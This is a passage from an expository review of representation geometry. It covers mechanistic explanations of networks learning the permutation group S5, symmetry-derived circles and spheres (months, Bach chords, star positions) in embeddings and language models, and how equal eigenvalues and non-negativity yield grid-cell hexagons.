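| Swap places 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Swap places 1 and 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Reverse the order of all five | 0 | −4 |

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), the preprint of the same work, writes the score as an inner product between $\rho(w)$ and a fixed matrix that depends on $v$ and the $\rho$-set. If that matrix were the identity, the score would be the trace of $\rho(w)$. For the values above, the trace explains only 53 per cent of the variance in the circuit's scores. Summing circuits with unrelated values brings the total closer to the trace, and with four circuits the trace would explain about 82 per cent of the variance.

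That is close to what Chughtai and colleagues measured. In their network, the standard trace explained 79 per cent of the variance that the sign did not explain, and 119 standard neurons are enough for four complete circuits. They attributed the rest of the variance to the difficulty of multiplying with ReLUs, but it may simply be what a few such circuits produce. Confirming this would require extracting the values from their network.

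The formula also explains why the absolute value works so well. Reversing the sign of $v$ gives another valid circuit, and the absolute value adds the two circuits together. The result is therefore not evidence for cosets over irreps.

The $\rho$-set account also explains why networks learn some irreps more often than others of the same dimension. Across 50 networks, Chughtai and colleagues found that the standard irrep appeared much more often than its product with the sign, even though both have dimension 4. In the second irrep, odd permutations also reverse the vectors, so the smallest $\rho$-set has ten members, the original five and their negatives. A complete circuit therefore needs 100 of the layer's 128 neurons, instead of 25. Wu and colleagues found that the size of the smallest $\rho$-set, unlike the dimension, correctly orders the irreps by how often networks learn them.

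### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Anyone can find the exact accuracy of a network for $S_5$ by running all 14,400 pairs. A good explanation should allow a shorter check. Theirs has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the $\rho$-set formula exactly.
2. Compute the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. The idealised scores depend only on $w$, so a single pair of inputs gives the lead for all of them.
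3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation makes the limit in step 3 large and the guaranteed accuracy low.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair of permutations. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for about half. A similar check based on the coset account alone gave no guarantee for any network, because it relied on worst-case assumptions about everything that account doesn't specify. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been stricter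 than necessary, so the failure isn't evidence against the neurons detecting cosets.

Wu and colleagues obtained no guarantee for 45 of the 100 networks. In these, they found that the neurons of a circuit didn't all share the same $v$, or that some pairs $(p,q)$ were missing. The formula above needs a shared $v$ and every pair, because its terms combine into a function of $w$ only if every neuron uses the same values. The average guarantee for the other 55 networks was 91.7 per cent.

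In all 100 networks, each weight vector belonged to one irrep and was constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a single weight vector, these two properties together are equivalent to the $\rho$-set form. Both earlier teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but nobody has yet shown how the neurons combine in about half the networks.

### What the irrep's block leaves open

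The dispute lasted because both sides relied on a Fourier transform for groups, which measures how much of a weight vector lies in each irrep's block but does not specify axes within the block. Every function in the standard irrep's block has the form $\operatorname{tr}(\rho(g)A)$ for some 4×4 matrix $A$. If $A$ is the identity, the function reaches its maximum at a single permutation, so it can't be constant on cosets. If $A=vp^\top$, the function is one of the coset patterns above. Both functions lie entirely in this 16-dimensional block, so the Fourier transform measures the same share in each block for both.

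An SVD wouldn't find the coset patterns either. In a complete standard circuit, the weights for the first input follow five patterns, one for each $p$. The patterns add up to zero, so they span only four dimensions, and by symmetry the four nonzero singular values are exactly equal. The SVD could therefore return any set of perpendicular axes for that space, but no such set could include all five patterns, because they aren't perpendicular to one another. Four circuits with independent lists of values would span all 16 dimensions, which matches the rank that Chughtai and colleagues found.

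The neurons provide the missing axes because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons' inputs among themselves would leave the singular values and the Fourier shares the same but change what the network computes. Stander and colleagues found the cosets by plotting the inputs of single neurons, and Wu and colleagues found the shared values by comparing the matrices $A$ of different neurons.

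### What training does to a single neuron

The theorem of He and colleagues, which says that training almost surely drives each neuron to one irrep and its complex conjugate, also describes the matrix $A$. They proved that the coefficient matrices for the first input, the second input and the output all converge to rank one, so each is a column times a row. For a real 4×4 matrix, that leaves 7 free numbers instead of 16. The three matrices also line up, in that each becomes a positive multiple of a product of the other two. Up to signs, the weights then have the form

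$$p^\top\rho(a)v,\qquad v^\top\rho(b)q,\qquad p^\top\rho(c)q,$$

the same pattern that Wu and colleagues observed. To prove it, He and colleagues showed that training steadily increases a certain energy, and that a random start has zero probability of ending at any other resting point.

The squaring neurons in this theorem make matrix multiplication easy, because the square of the sum of the two inputs includes twice their product, $p^\top\rho(a)vv^\top\rho(b)q$. If four neurons share $p$ and $q$ but have perpendicular unit vectors $v$, the matrices $vv^\top$ sum to the identity, so the four products sum to $p^\top\rho(ab)q$. Together, such neurons would multiply the matrices, much as Chughtai and colleagues proposed, although no single neuron does.

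The theorem's setting differs from that of the $S_5$ experiments more than this agreement suggests. Its networks train on the complete multiplication table, so it can't explain success on unseen pairs. It also relies on the small-score approximation and treats training as a continuous process that keeps every weight vector at a fixed length. He et al. describe how all the neurons combine, but only for commutative groups, where every complex irrep is one-dimensional and the rank is one anyway.

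The theorem also allows $p$ and $q$ to be any vectors. In the ReLU networks they came from a small set that the group permutes, which makes the weights constant on cosets. The theorem therefore supports the role of irreps and the alignment between layers, but it doesn't explain why the cosets appear.

### Two groups with the same traces

In 2026, a forum contributor tried to distinguish between the two accounts using two groups of 104 elements that have identical tables of traces. One is the dihedral group, the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with 52 corners. The other is the dicyclic group, in which only one operation besides the identity undoes itself. Both have 25 two-dimensional irreps. All of the dihedral group's can be written with real matrices, but 13 of the dicyclic group's are quaternionic and need complex matrices.

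The contributor trained small transformers on both groups and checked whether the answer's coset could be read from their internal vectors more accurately than the irreps in use would allow. On average, it could not, across the 105 random seeds for which both networks generalised. This is weak evidence against the coset account, because Stander and colleagues had already argued that coset patterns show up as a concentration on irreps, so their account doesn't predict any information beyond the irreps. The test also covered only subgroups whose left and right cosets coincide, while most of the neurons that Stander and colleagues described use subgroups whose left and right cosets differ.

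A second measure compared how well full irrep matrices and traces alone explained the output scores. On average, the full matrices explained an extra 0.063 of the variance for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic one. The contributor had expected the dicyclic group to show the larger advantage, and an earlier round with 27 seeds had found no significant difference. The clearest result was that the dihedral network generalised for 129 of 138 seeds, while the dicyclic one did so for 112 and typically needed twice as many passes through the data. Neither account predicts this gap, which seemed to disappear in a few trial runs with wider networks.

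The dicyclic group allows a sharper test. Its one special operation acts as the identity in every irrep that isn't quaternionic, so a network must use at least one quaternionic irrep to tell all the answers apart. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps, only the identity leaves any nonzero vector in place, so weights that belong to one of these 12 can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. If trained networks rely on these irreps, exact cosets can't be the general explanation, although approximate ones, like those in modular addition, still could be.

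## Months, chords and stars in language models

The networks described so far learned a group because researchers trained them on its table of operations. Language models train on ordinary text, yet some of their concepts form similar shapes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that take more than one direction to represent. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the months of the year and the days of the week arranged in order around circles.

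A model could have such a circle because the circle helps it do calendar arithmetic, or because writers treat the months alike, which makes the text itself symmetric.

### From word counts to circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the second explanation. They began with word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. Each word gets one fixed vector, and training uses only how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words $i$ and $j$, let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their frequencies and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which they occur within 16 words of each other. The matrix that matters is

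$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never do. Karkada and others had found earlier that training approximately computes the strongest eigenvectors of this matrix and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. PCA of the embeddings therefore recovers these eigenvectors.

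Now suppose that two months occur together according to their distance in the calendar alone, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. The 12×12 block for the months is then circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. If $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue at frequency $k$, month $m$ has the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_k}{12}}\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi km}{12}\right),\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_k}{12}}\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi km}{12}\right)$$

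for each frequency from 1 to 5. The cosine and sine have the same size, which makes each pair a circle. The first goes round once a year and the second twice. Adding one axis of the second circle to the plane of the first bends the loop into a saddle, which researchers call a "Pringle" after the crisp. The precise theorem fixes the coordinates only up to a rotation within each plane, as one would expect from equal eigenvalues.

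In the networks for modular addition, PCA could mix frequencies because several of them were about equally strong. The frequencies for months in text differ in strength. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for pairs of months fall off roughly exponentially with the distance between them, and in such a pattern the slowest wave is always the strongest, so the top two components of the months tend to show a clean circle.

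They checked this on word embeddings from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and on the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The months formed a loop in both. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is usually a verb, so they left it out when computing the components. In Gemma, it appeared in its proper place when the prompt made clear that it was a month. In another test, they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates followed the predicted closed curves. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their overall scale, partly because $M$ also has negative eigenvalues, which the embeddings treat as positive.

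### Years have two ends

Years don't wrap around. If the matrix entry for a pair of years depends only on how far apart they are, the matrix is still constant along its diagonals, but a shift by one year pushes the last year off the end. The shift is therefore no longer a symmetry, and the eigenvalues don't have to come in pairs.

Karkada and colleagues solved this case for entries that fall off as $e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}$, with the years spread evenly from $x=-1$ to $x=1$. The components are again waves, and a wave $\cos kx$ or $\sin kx$ has an eigenvalue proportional to

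$$\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}.$$

The same expression holds on a closed loop, where $k$ is a whole multiple of $\pi$ and each value serves a cosine and a sine. On an open line, $k$ takes in-between values and each serves one wave only. With $\sigma=1$, the first four eigenvalues are:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Open line | 0.391 | 0.170 | 0.080 | 0.048 |

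So waves alone don't imply repeated eigenvalues. Both rows come from the same rule about distance, but only the loop has cyclic symmetry.

The embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 form a bent, open curve, as predicted for an open line. Plotting two components against each other gives Lissajous curves with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that their years aren't interchangeable with the rest.

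The waves also explain why researchers can recover a year from a model's internal vectors with a linear formula. A sum of a few waves approximates a straight line, and each further wave improves the fit. Karkada and colleagues proved that for a one-dimensional concept, the squared error falls at least about as fast as one over the number of components. A successful linear read-out of dates is therefore not evidence that the model stores the date along a single direction.

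### Deleting the month pairs

The circle does not depend only on the 144 matrix entries for pairs of months. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting all of these entries to zero, the value for unrelated words. (The abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the experiment edited the matrix directly.) Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, computed from the full vocabulary of 25,000 words, still put the months on a circle in the right order. The inner products of the month vectors even came close to the original values of the deleted entries.

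Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Suppose that each of $N$ such words is most frequent at its own time of year, and that its frequency rises and falls around that peak in the same way as every other word's. Averaging over the year gives an $N\times N$ matrix whose entries depend only on the distance between two words' peaks. This matrix is circulant, and the months are only twelve of its rows.

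The eigenvalues of the large matrix and the gaps between those of neighboring frequencies grow in proportion to $N$. Deleting the month pairs changes a fixed number of entries, however large $N$ is. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the plane of each strong frequency therefore hardly moves.

A smaller version of the test supports this. Ten seasonal words and the twelve months were enough to recover the circle without any month–month entries. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, left the months in the wrong order. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helper words, and it was lower for seasonal words than for random ones.

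### From the calendar to any finite group

Storan and colleagues, whose theorem on repeated eigenvalues came up earlier, also derived the eigenvectors. Their result applies to a set of $n$ words if a group acts on it so that exactly one operation takes any given word to any other. Pick one word as the starting point, and every other word corresponds to the operation $g$ that reaches it. If the matrix $M$ doesn't change under the group, the coordinates of that word are

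$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda d}{n}}\;\rho(g)_{as},$$

where $\rho(g)_{as}$ is the entry in row $a$ and column $s$ of a $d$-dimensional irrep's matrix. All $d$ entries of a column share the eigenvalue $\lambda$. For complex irreps one takes real and imaginary parts, and for the twelve shifts of the calendar this gives back the circles.

They repeated the months on a smaller sample of Wikipedia with 17 million words. Replacing every entry by the average for its distance accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the matrix, so the symmetry is good but not exact. The leading eigenvalues show the same thing:

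| Component | Eigenvalue | Main frequency | Share of the component at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 1.59 | 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2 | 88% |

The eigenvalues are only loosely paired. The gap inside the first pair is 0.58, and the gap between the two pairs is 0.71. A researcher who saw only the eigenvalues might not have paired them, but the frequencies show the pairing. The axis lengths are the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the first "circle" is an ellipse about 17 per cent longer than it is wide. Its long axis may well reflect a real difference between seasons, since the two eigenvalues are far enough apart for the axis PCA finds to have some basis in the data.

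Storan and colleagues rotated the predicted circles to fit the observed planes, then took the cosine of the angle between each month's predicted and actual vectors. The average was 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months. The word "May", which again needed care, occurs 19,115 times in the sample, about six times as often as a typical month. Keeping only the 3,129 uses of "May" next to a number or another month raised the average cosine from 0.90 to 0.96.

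### Twenty-four chords in Bach

Storan and colleagues also tested a group in which the order of operations matters, unlike in the group for the months. They used the twelve major and twelve minor triads, which are chords of three notes. Transposition moves every note up by the same number of semitones. Inversion flips the pattern of notes upside down and turns major triads into minor ones. Together they make 24 operations with the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a twelve-sided polygon. For any two triads, exactly one of these operations takes the first to the second.

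The text was J. S. Bach's 371 chorales, written as a sequence of 24,374 chords, and the matrix $M$ recorded which chords occur within three places of each other. Averaging all entries that the group would make equal left 19 free numbers out of 300 and still accounted for 82.2 per cent of the variation ($R^2=0.822$). None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords did as well. Using transposition alone leaves 26 free numbers and accounts for 83.0 per cent, so adding inversion lowers the figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

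This group has five two-dimensional irreps, and each occupies a block of four directions. A block has one eigenvalue if conjugate operations have equal entries, and can have two if they don't. The entries are unequal in Bach. Equality would require C major to co-occur with A minor no more than with C-sharp minor, relative to how common those chords are, and imposing it cut the explained variation to 43.5 per cent. The four directions should therefore split into two pairs with different eigenvalues, and the leading pair can form a distinct plane.

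To identify a plane without relying on its axes, Storan and colleagues used its isotypic energy. Let $P_\rho$ project onto the isotypic subspace of an irrep $\rho$, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane. The energy is

$$\tfrac12\left(\|P_\rho v_1\|^2+\|P_\rho v_2\|^2\right).$$

The measure is 1 if the plane lies inside the isotypic subspace, and a random plane scores 4/24, or 0.17. Rotating $v_1$ and $v_2$ within the plane doesn't change the score, so it doesn't matter which axes PCA returned. The leading plane scored 0.958, and the next two scored 0.873 and 0.662 for two other irreps. But the measure depends on choosing the right plane. If two irreps had nearly equal eigenvalues, PCA could mix their planes and lower both scores.

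In the leading plane, each semitone is a turn of 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, and $7\times150=1{,}050$ degrees is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours on the circle. This is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to arrange keys. An earlier study had found it in embeddings of chords from about 89,000 popular songs. The minor triads form a second circle of the same radius, offset from the first.

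The predicted and observed positions in this plane agreed with an average cosine of 0.98. The prediction takes its radius and offset from the averaged Bach matrix, so this cosine measures only how little the averaging changes the leading plane. In a more informative test on unseen music, the averaged matrix from twelve chorales predicted the first three planes of a separate set of chorales with a cosine of 0.892, while the raw matrix needed about fifty chorales to do as well. With all the training data, the raw matrix did slightly better, which is consistent with a symmetry that is real but approximate.

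The same circles appeared, with a cosine of 0.91, in one layer of ChordBERT, a small transformer that learns to fill in missing chords. Storan and colleagues picked that layer for its high isotypic energy, so the result describes the model's best layer rather than a typical one.

### A sphere of stars

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (July 2026) reported a shape with more dimensions. They gave seven open models 25 prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", replacing X with the names of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They reduced the internal vectors at the end of the prompt to a few principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the object's true position on a sphere. They tested the map by predicting each object's position from a fit to the others.

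The map worked in six of the seven models. At the best layer in each, it accounted for 65 to 85 per cent of the variance in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, did far worse on this test, although it placed over 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree when asked for their coordinates.

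Berdnikov and Liokumovich considered two other shapes, a flat star chart and a three-dimensional map. A flat chart has a coordinate that jumps from 360 degrees to zero at a seam, and they found no sign of such a coordinate in the top eight components. A three-dimensional map would put distant stars further out, but the length of the vectors had no consistent relation to distance. They concluded that the models have an irreducible spherical feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open whether word statistics could explain the spherical feature.

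### The components after the sphere

Storan and colleagues took up that question in October 2026 with the published activations. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the symmetry group is all rotations of the sphere, and the components are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine and cosine waves. They come in degrees. Degree 1 consists of the coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$ themselves. Degree 2 has five patterns, $xy$, $yz$, $xz$, $x^2-y^2$ and $3z^2-1$. Degree 3 has seven. In general degree $\ell$ has $2\ell+1$, and symmetry forces all of them to share the eigenvalue

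$$c_\ell=\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}C(t)\,P_\ell(t)\,dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is the similarity of two objects whose angle has cosine $t$, and $P_\ell$ is a standard polynomial, with $P_1=t$ and $P_2=(3t^2-1)/2$.

If similarity were exactly proportional to the cosine, only degree 1 would occur and the objects would lie on a plain sphere in three dimensions. Any other curve brings in higher degrees. For $C(t)=t+t^2$, which is 2 for the same place and 0 for places at right angles or opposite each other, the spectrum is 0.333 three times and then 0.133 five times. If the eigenvalues fall with degree, the components for the sky should therefore come in blocks of three, then five, then seven.

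In Mistral Large 2, the model that they examined most closely, components 1 to 4 were mostly degree 1, components 5 to 8 mostly degree 2, and degree 3 came next. A random pattern over the 188 objects would have under 3 per cent of its strength in degree 1 or 2, and most of these components had between 50 and 90 per cent in one degree. The seven models compare as follows, each at the layer where position is easiest to read:

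| Model | Variation in similarity explained by angle | Order of the degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 1, then 2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | 1, then 2, then 3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48% | 1, then 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | one swap between 1 and 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | one swap between 1 and 2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 24% | borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | scrambled |

Storan and colleagues count the first five as agreeing with the theory. Even in the good cases, angle explains about half of the variation, so these models represent much about the objects besides their positions.

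The first block has four components instead of three because it combines the three directions for the sphere with one for the type of object. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had already found this fourth direction, a strong one that separates stars from constellations and is unrelated to position. PCA spread degree 1 over all four components. This mixing isn't visible in the labels, since each component is labeled with the degree that has the largest share, even if most of the component is about something else. When Storan and colleagues looked for the best three-dimensional subspace within the first four components, the objects matched their true positions with an average cosine of 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled names. Karkada and colleagues had found a similar unrelated direction in Gemma's map of the United States, where the first component picked out states whose names consist of two tokens.

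The five degree-2 patterns were spread less neatly, over components 5 to 12. The best five-dimensional subspace within those components gave a cosine of 0.73.

### Was the first reading wrong?

Storan and colleagues write in their abstract that they explain and reproduce the spherical representation, but they go too far in their introduction when they state that it "is not a sphere". The first three coordinates already give every point of the sky a different position, so adding the patterns of degree 2 and 3 can't make two points coincide or tear the surface. These patterns bend the sphere into more dimensions, as the second circle bends the loop of the months into a saddle. The result is still a closed two-dimensional surface with the topology of a sphere, and the evidence against a flat chart and a distance map still holds.

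The first reading missed everything beyond degree 1, which was almost inevitable because Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted $x$, $y$ and $z$. On evenly spread points, the patterns of degree 2 have no correlation with these coordinates, so a linear fit gives them no weight, however strong they are.

The omission matters for anyone who counts features. One sphere with three degrees occupies 15 directions, and a researcher who had found the sphere in the first few might look for separate meanings in the rest. They have none, because the value of $xy$ follows from $x$ and $y$. By the definition of Engels and colleagues, all 15 directions would belong to one irreducible feature. (The published data contain 16 components per layer, just enough for these and the star–constellation direction.)

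Whether word statistics are the cause is less certain. Storan and colleagues tested 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which the entries of $M$ correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between objects. Embeddings from these four books, 131,000 words in all, placed 39 objects on the sphere with a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled names. But this correlation is very nearly what $c_1$ measures, so they had selected books with a strong degree 1. The degree 2 result is less affected by this selection, but it is weaker, at 0.39, and 5 per cent of shuffles reach 0.35. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the model's 0.92, and a large model's training data could easily include that much.

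When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used general prompts, such as "X is known for", the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components. A fixed table of word pairs can't explain why the prompt matters. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems are about word embeddings, and that applying them to a language model's activations is an empirical step.

### Circles that the arithmetic doesn't use

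The months form a circle in word embeddings, even though word embeddings don't calculate anything. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also found cyclic structures, along with clusters of related words, in small networks that compress lists of the words in passages of internet text. Correlations between words were enough to produce both, more often in networks with weight decay. A circle in a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model does arithmetic on it.

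Besides finding the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the circular part of the internal vectors in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions about days and months. They concluded from the effects that the circles are the basic unit of the calculation.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation in a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. They found evidence for this by copying part of the internal vector from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February", and copying from the question about August into an unrelated sum produced 14 or, oddly, 114. Even when the model answered a months question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the copied vector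 gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases.

The sum forms in layer 18, at the last word of the question. In that layer, Feucht and colleagues found circles for numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Just 28 neurons perform most of the addition, and deleting them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout, but at the last word they couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. So the model adds on circles, much as the small networks of Nanda and colleagues do, but it uses circles for decimal numbers rather than one with the calendar's period of twelve.

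The two findings may be compatible. If later layers read the month's identity from the circle at "August" and turn it into the number 8, changing the circle would change the answer even though the model does no addition on the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may compute the answer differently.

A related dispute concerns the space between the points. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal vector along a curve through such points changes its output in step with the distance moved, and treats this as a causal link between geometry and behaviour. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that, for the days of the week, the output changes this steadily only for pushes in layers close to the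 output. When they pushed at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed near each day's point, then switched quickly to the next day.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between two days on the ring represent anything. Naming a time of day moved the vector around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. In excerpts from web pages, the days formed seven separate clusters after they subtracted the shift that each context gives equally to all seven days.

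In the symmetry theory, a group of seven shifts determines only where seven points go. The researcher adds the curve through them. Calendar dates are different because text names the points between one month and the next, and in the Wikipedia embeddings those dates fill in the loop.

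## Grid cells: how equal eigenvalues leave the pattern undecided

The star maps had blocks of three, five and seven equal eigenvalues because similarity on a sphere depends only on angle. On a flat floor, where similarity depends only on distance, many more eigenvalues can be equal. Neuroscientists encountered this case while trying to explain a pattern in the brain.

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. In a small enclosure, each one fires only when the animal is at one or two places. Grid cells, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places. According to the review *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, these places are evenly spaced in a hexagonal pattern.

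### A ring of equally good waves

Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, asked whether grid cells could arise from the signals of place cells. They simulated an animal wandering through a square box covered by 625 place cells. An output neuron computed a weighted sum of the place cells' activity, and its weights changed by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. With the version they used, the weights converge to the first principal component of the place-cell activity. Plotting each weight at the centre of its cell's firing field turns the component into a map of the box.

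The simulated place cells all have the same shape and cover the box evenly, and an animal that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. This means the covariance of two cells depends only on the displacement between them, so the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are waves, as they were for the clock. In two dimensions these are plane waves $\cos(\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x+\varphi)$, with parallel ridges like corrugated iron. The vector $\mathbf k$ points across the ridges, and its length is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength.

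The firing fields are also round, so apart from the effect of the box, turning a wave doesn't change its eigenvalue. All waves of one wavelength then have the same eigenvalue, and their vectors $\mathbf k$ form a ring. Any sum of waves from the ring with the largest eigenvalue is an equally good first component. One wave gives stripes, two at right angles give squares, three at 60 degrees give hexagons, and many in random directions give an irregular pattern. The eigenvalues determine the wavelength but not which of these patterns appears.

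The radius of the best ring depends on the shape of the place cells. Dordek and colleagues mostly used a difference of two Gaussians, a central peak of width $\sigma_1$ surrounded by a zone of negative activity of width $\sigma_2$, with an average of zero. The eigenvalue is then proportional to

$$\left(e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the length of $\mathbf k$. If $\sigma_2=2\sigma_1$, the maximum is at a wavelength of about $6.5\,\sigma_1$. With a single Gaussian, the eigenvalue is largest at $k=0$ and falls steadily, so the best waves are simply the longest ones that fit in the box.

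### What the box selects

Only waves that complete a whole number of cycles across the box fit into it, so the ring becomes a set of separate points. For a box 100 units wide with $\sigma_1=3.75$ and $\sigma_2=7.5$, the formula gives these leading waves:

| Cycles along the two sides | Number of waves | Eigenvalue relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 0.999 |
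| 3 and 3 | 4 | 0.995 |
| 4 and 2 | 8 | 0.971 |
| 3 and 2 | 8 | 0.952 |

The flips and quarter turns of the square make the eigenvalues within each row equal. For instance, waves with 4 and 1 cycles can run in four directions, each with a cosine and a sine. Eigenvalues in different rows are nearly equal because the full rotational symmetry still holds approximately. They can also be exactly equal, as for waves with 5 and 0 cycles and waves with 4 and 3, because $5^2=4^2+3^2$.

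In one of Dordek and colleagues' simulations, the first twenty eigenvalues formed groups of 4, 8, 4 and 4, with small differences inside each group because the animal's random path covered the box slightly unevenly. The output neuron's weights looked like mixtures of the first four components and formed squares. Squares are expected when the four leading waves run parallel to the walls, because any mixture of both directions looks roughly square, while pure stripes would require one direction to be absent.

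Real connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are mostly excitatory, so the researchers repeated the simulations with weights that couldn't go below zero. The patterns became hexagonal. They measured this with a gridness score, which rotates a map of the pattern's correlations with itself and compares it with the original. The score is the average correlation after turns of 60 and 120 degrees minus the average after turns of 30, 90 and 150 degrees. A similar score measures squares. The averages over about 1,500 simulations of each kind were:

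| | Hexagonal score | Square score |
|---|---|---|
| Network, unrestricted weights | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Network, non-negative weights | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Direct PCA, unrestricted | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Direct PCA, non-negative | 1.13 | 0.10 |

The network with non-negative weights reached hexagons even when it started from squares or stripes.

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) found the same dependence in the network of Dordek and colleagues and in two kinds of recurrent network. The recurrent networks had to track an animal's position from its velocity, a task called path integration, and report it as place-cell activity. With broad Gaussian place cells, all three networks produced square patterns, because the best waves were the few longest ones, which run parallel to the walls. With narrower difference-of-Gaussians cells, the ring was larger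 and passed near many allowed waves, and all three produced irregular patterns, some of which looked hexagonal by accident. When the researchers also required non-negative activity, all three produced regular hexagons.

### Why non-negative values favour three waves

Sorscher and colleagues explained the hexagons by adding a penalty for negative values to the PCA objective. For a map $g(\mathbf x)$, they approximated the penalty by

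$$s_0+s_1g+s_2g^2+s_3g^3$$

and averaged it over the box. The constant $s_0$ affects all maps equally. The linear term affects only a map's constant background, and the quadratic term is the same for all maps of equal total strength. That leaves the cubic term to break the tie.

Cubing a sum of waves produces products of three waves. Such a product averages to zero unless the three wave vectors, each taken with either sign, can add to zero. Vectors of equal length can do this only if they are 120 degrees apart. Since $\mathbf k$ and $-\mathbf k$ describe the same wave, the ridges then cross at 60 degrees. If the phases also match, the waves form a hexagonal array of peaks.

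The difference is visible in the patterns themselves. The table scales each one so that its average square is 1:

| Pattern | Highest point | Lowest point | Average cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Squares, equal waves | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Hexagons | 2.45 | −1.22 | 0.82 |

Stripes and squares have troughs as deep as their peaks are high. Hexagons have tall peaks and shallow troughs, so they need less added background to stay above zero.

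Dordek and colleagues reached the same conclusion by calculating how much of the weights' squared strength that background takes up. The total squared strength is fixed, and only the part on the ring captures much variance. They proved that for a very sharp ring, non-negative stripes and squares can have at most half of their squared strength there, and they reported a hexagonal solution with 51 per cent. The true margin is wider, since a hexagonal array of round Gaussian bumps, with the width chosen to maximise this share, has 61 per cent on the ring, while the best square array of such bumps has 47 per cent.

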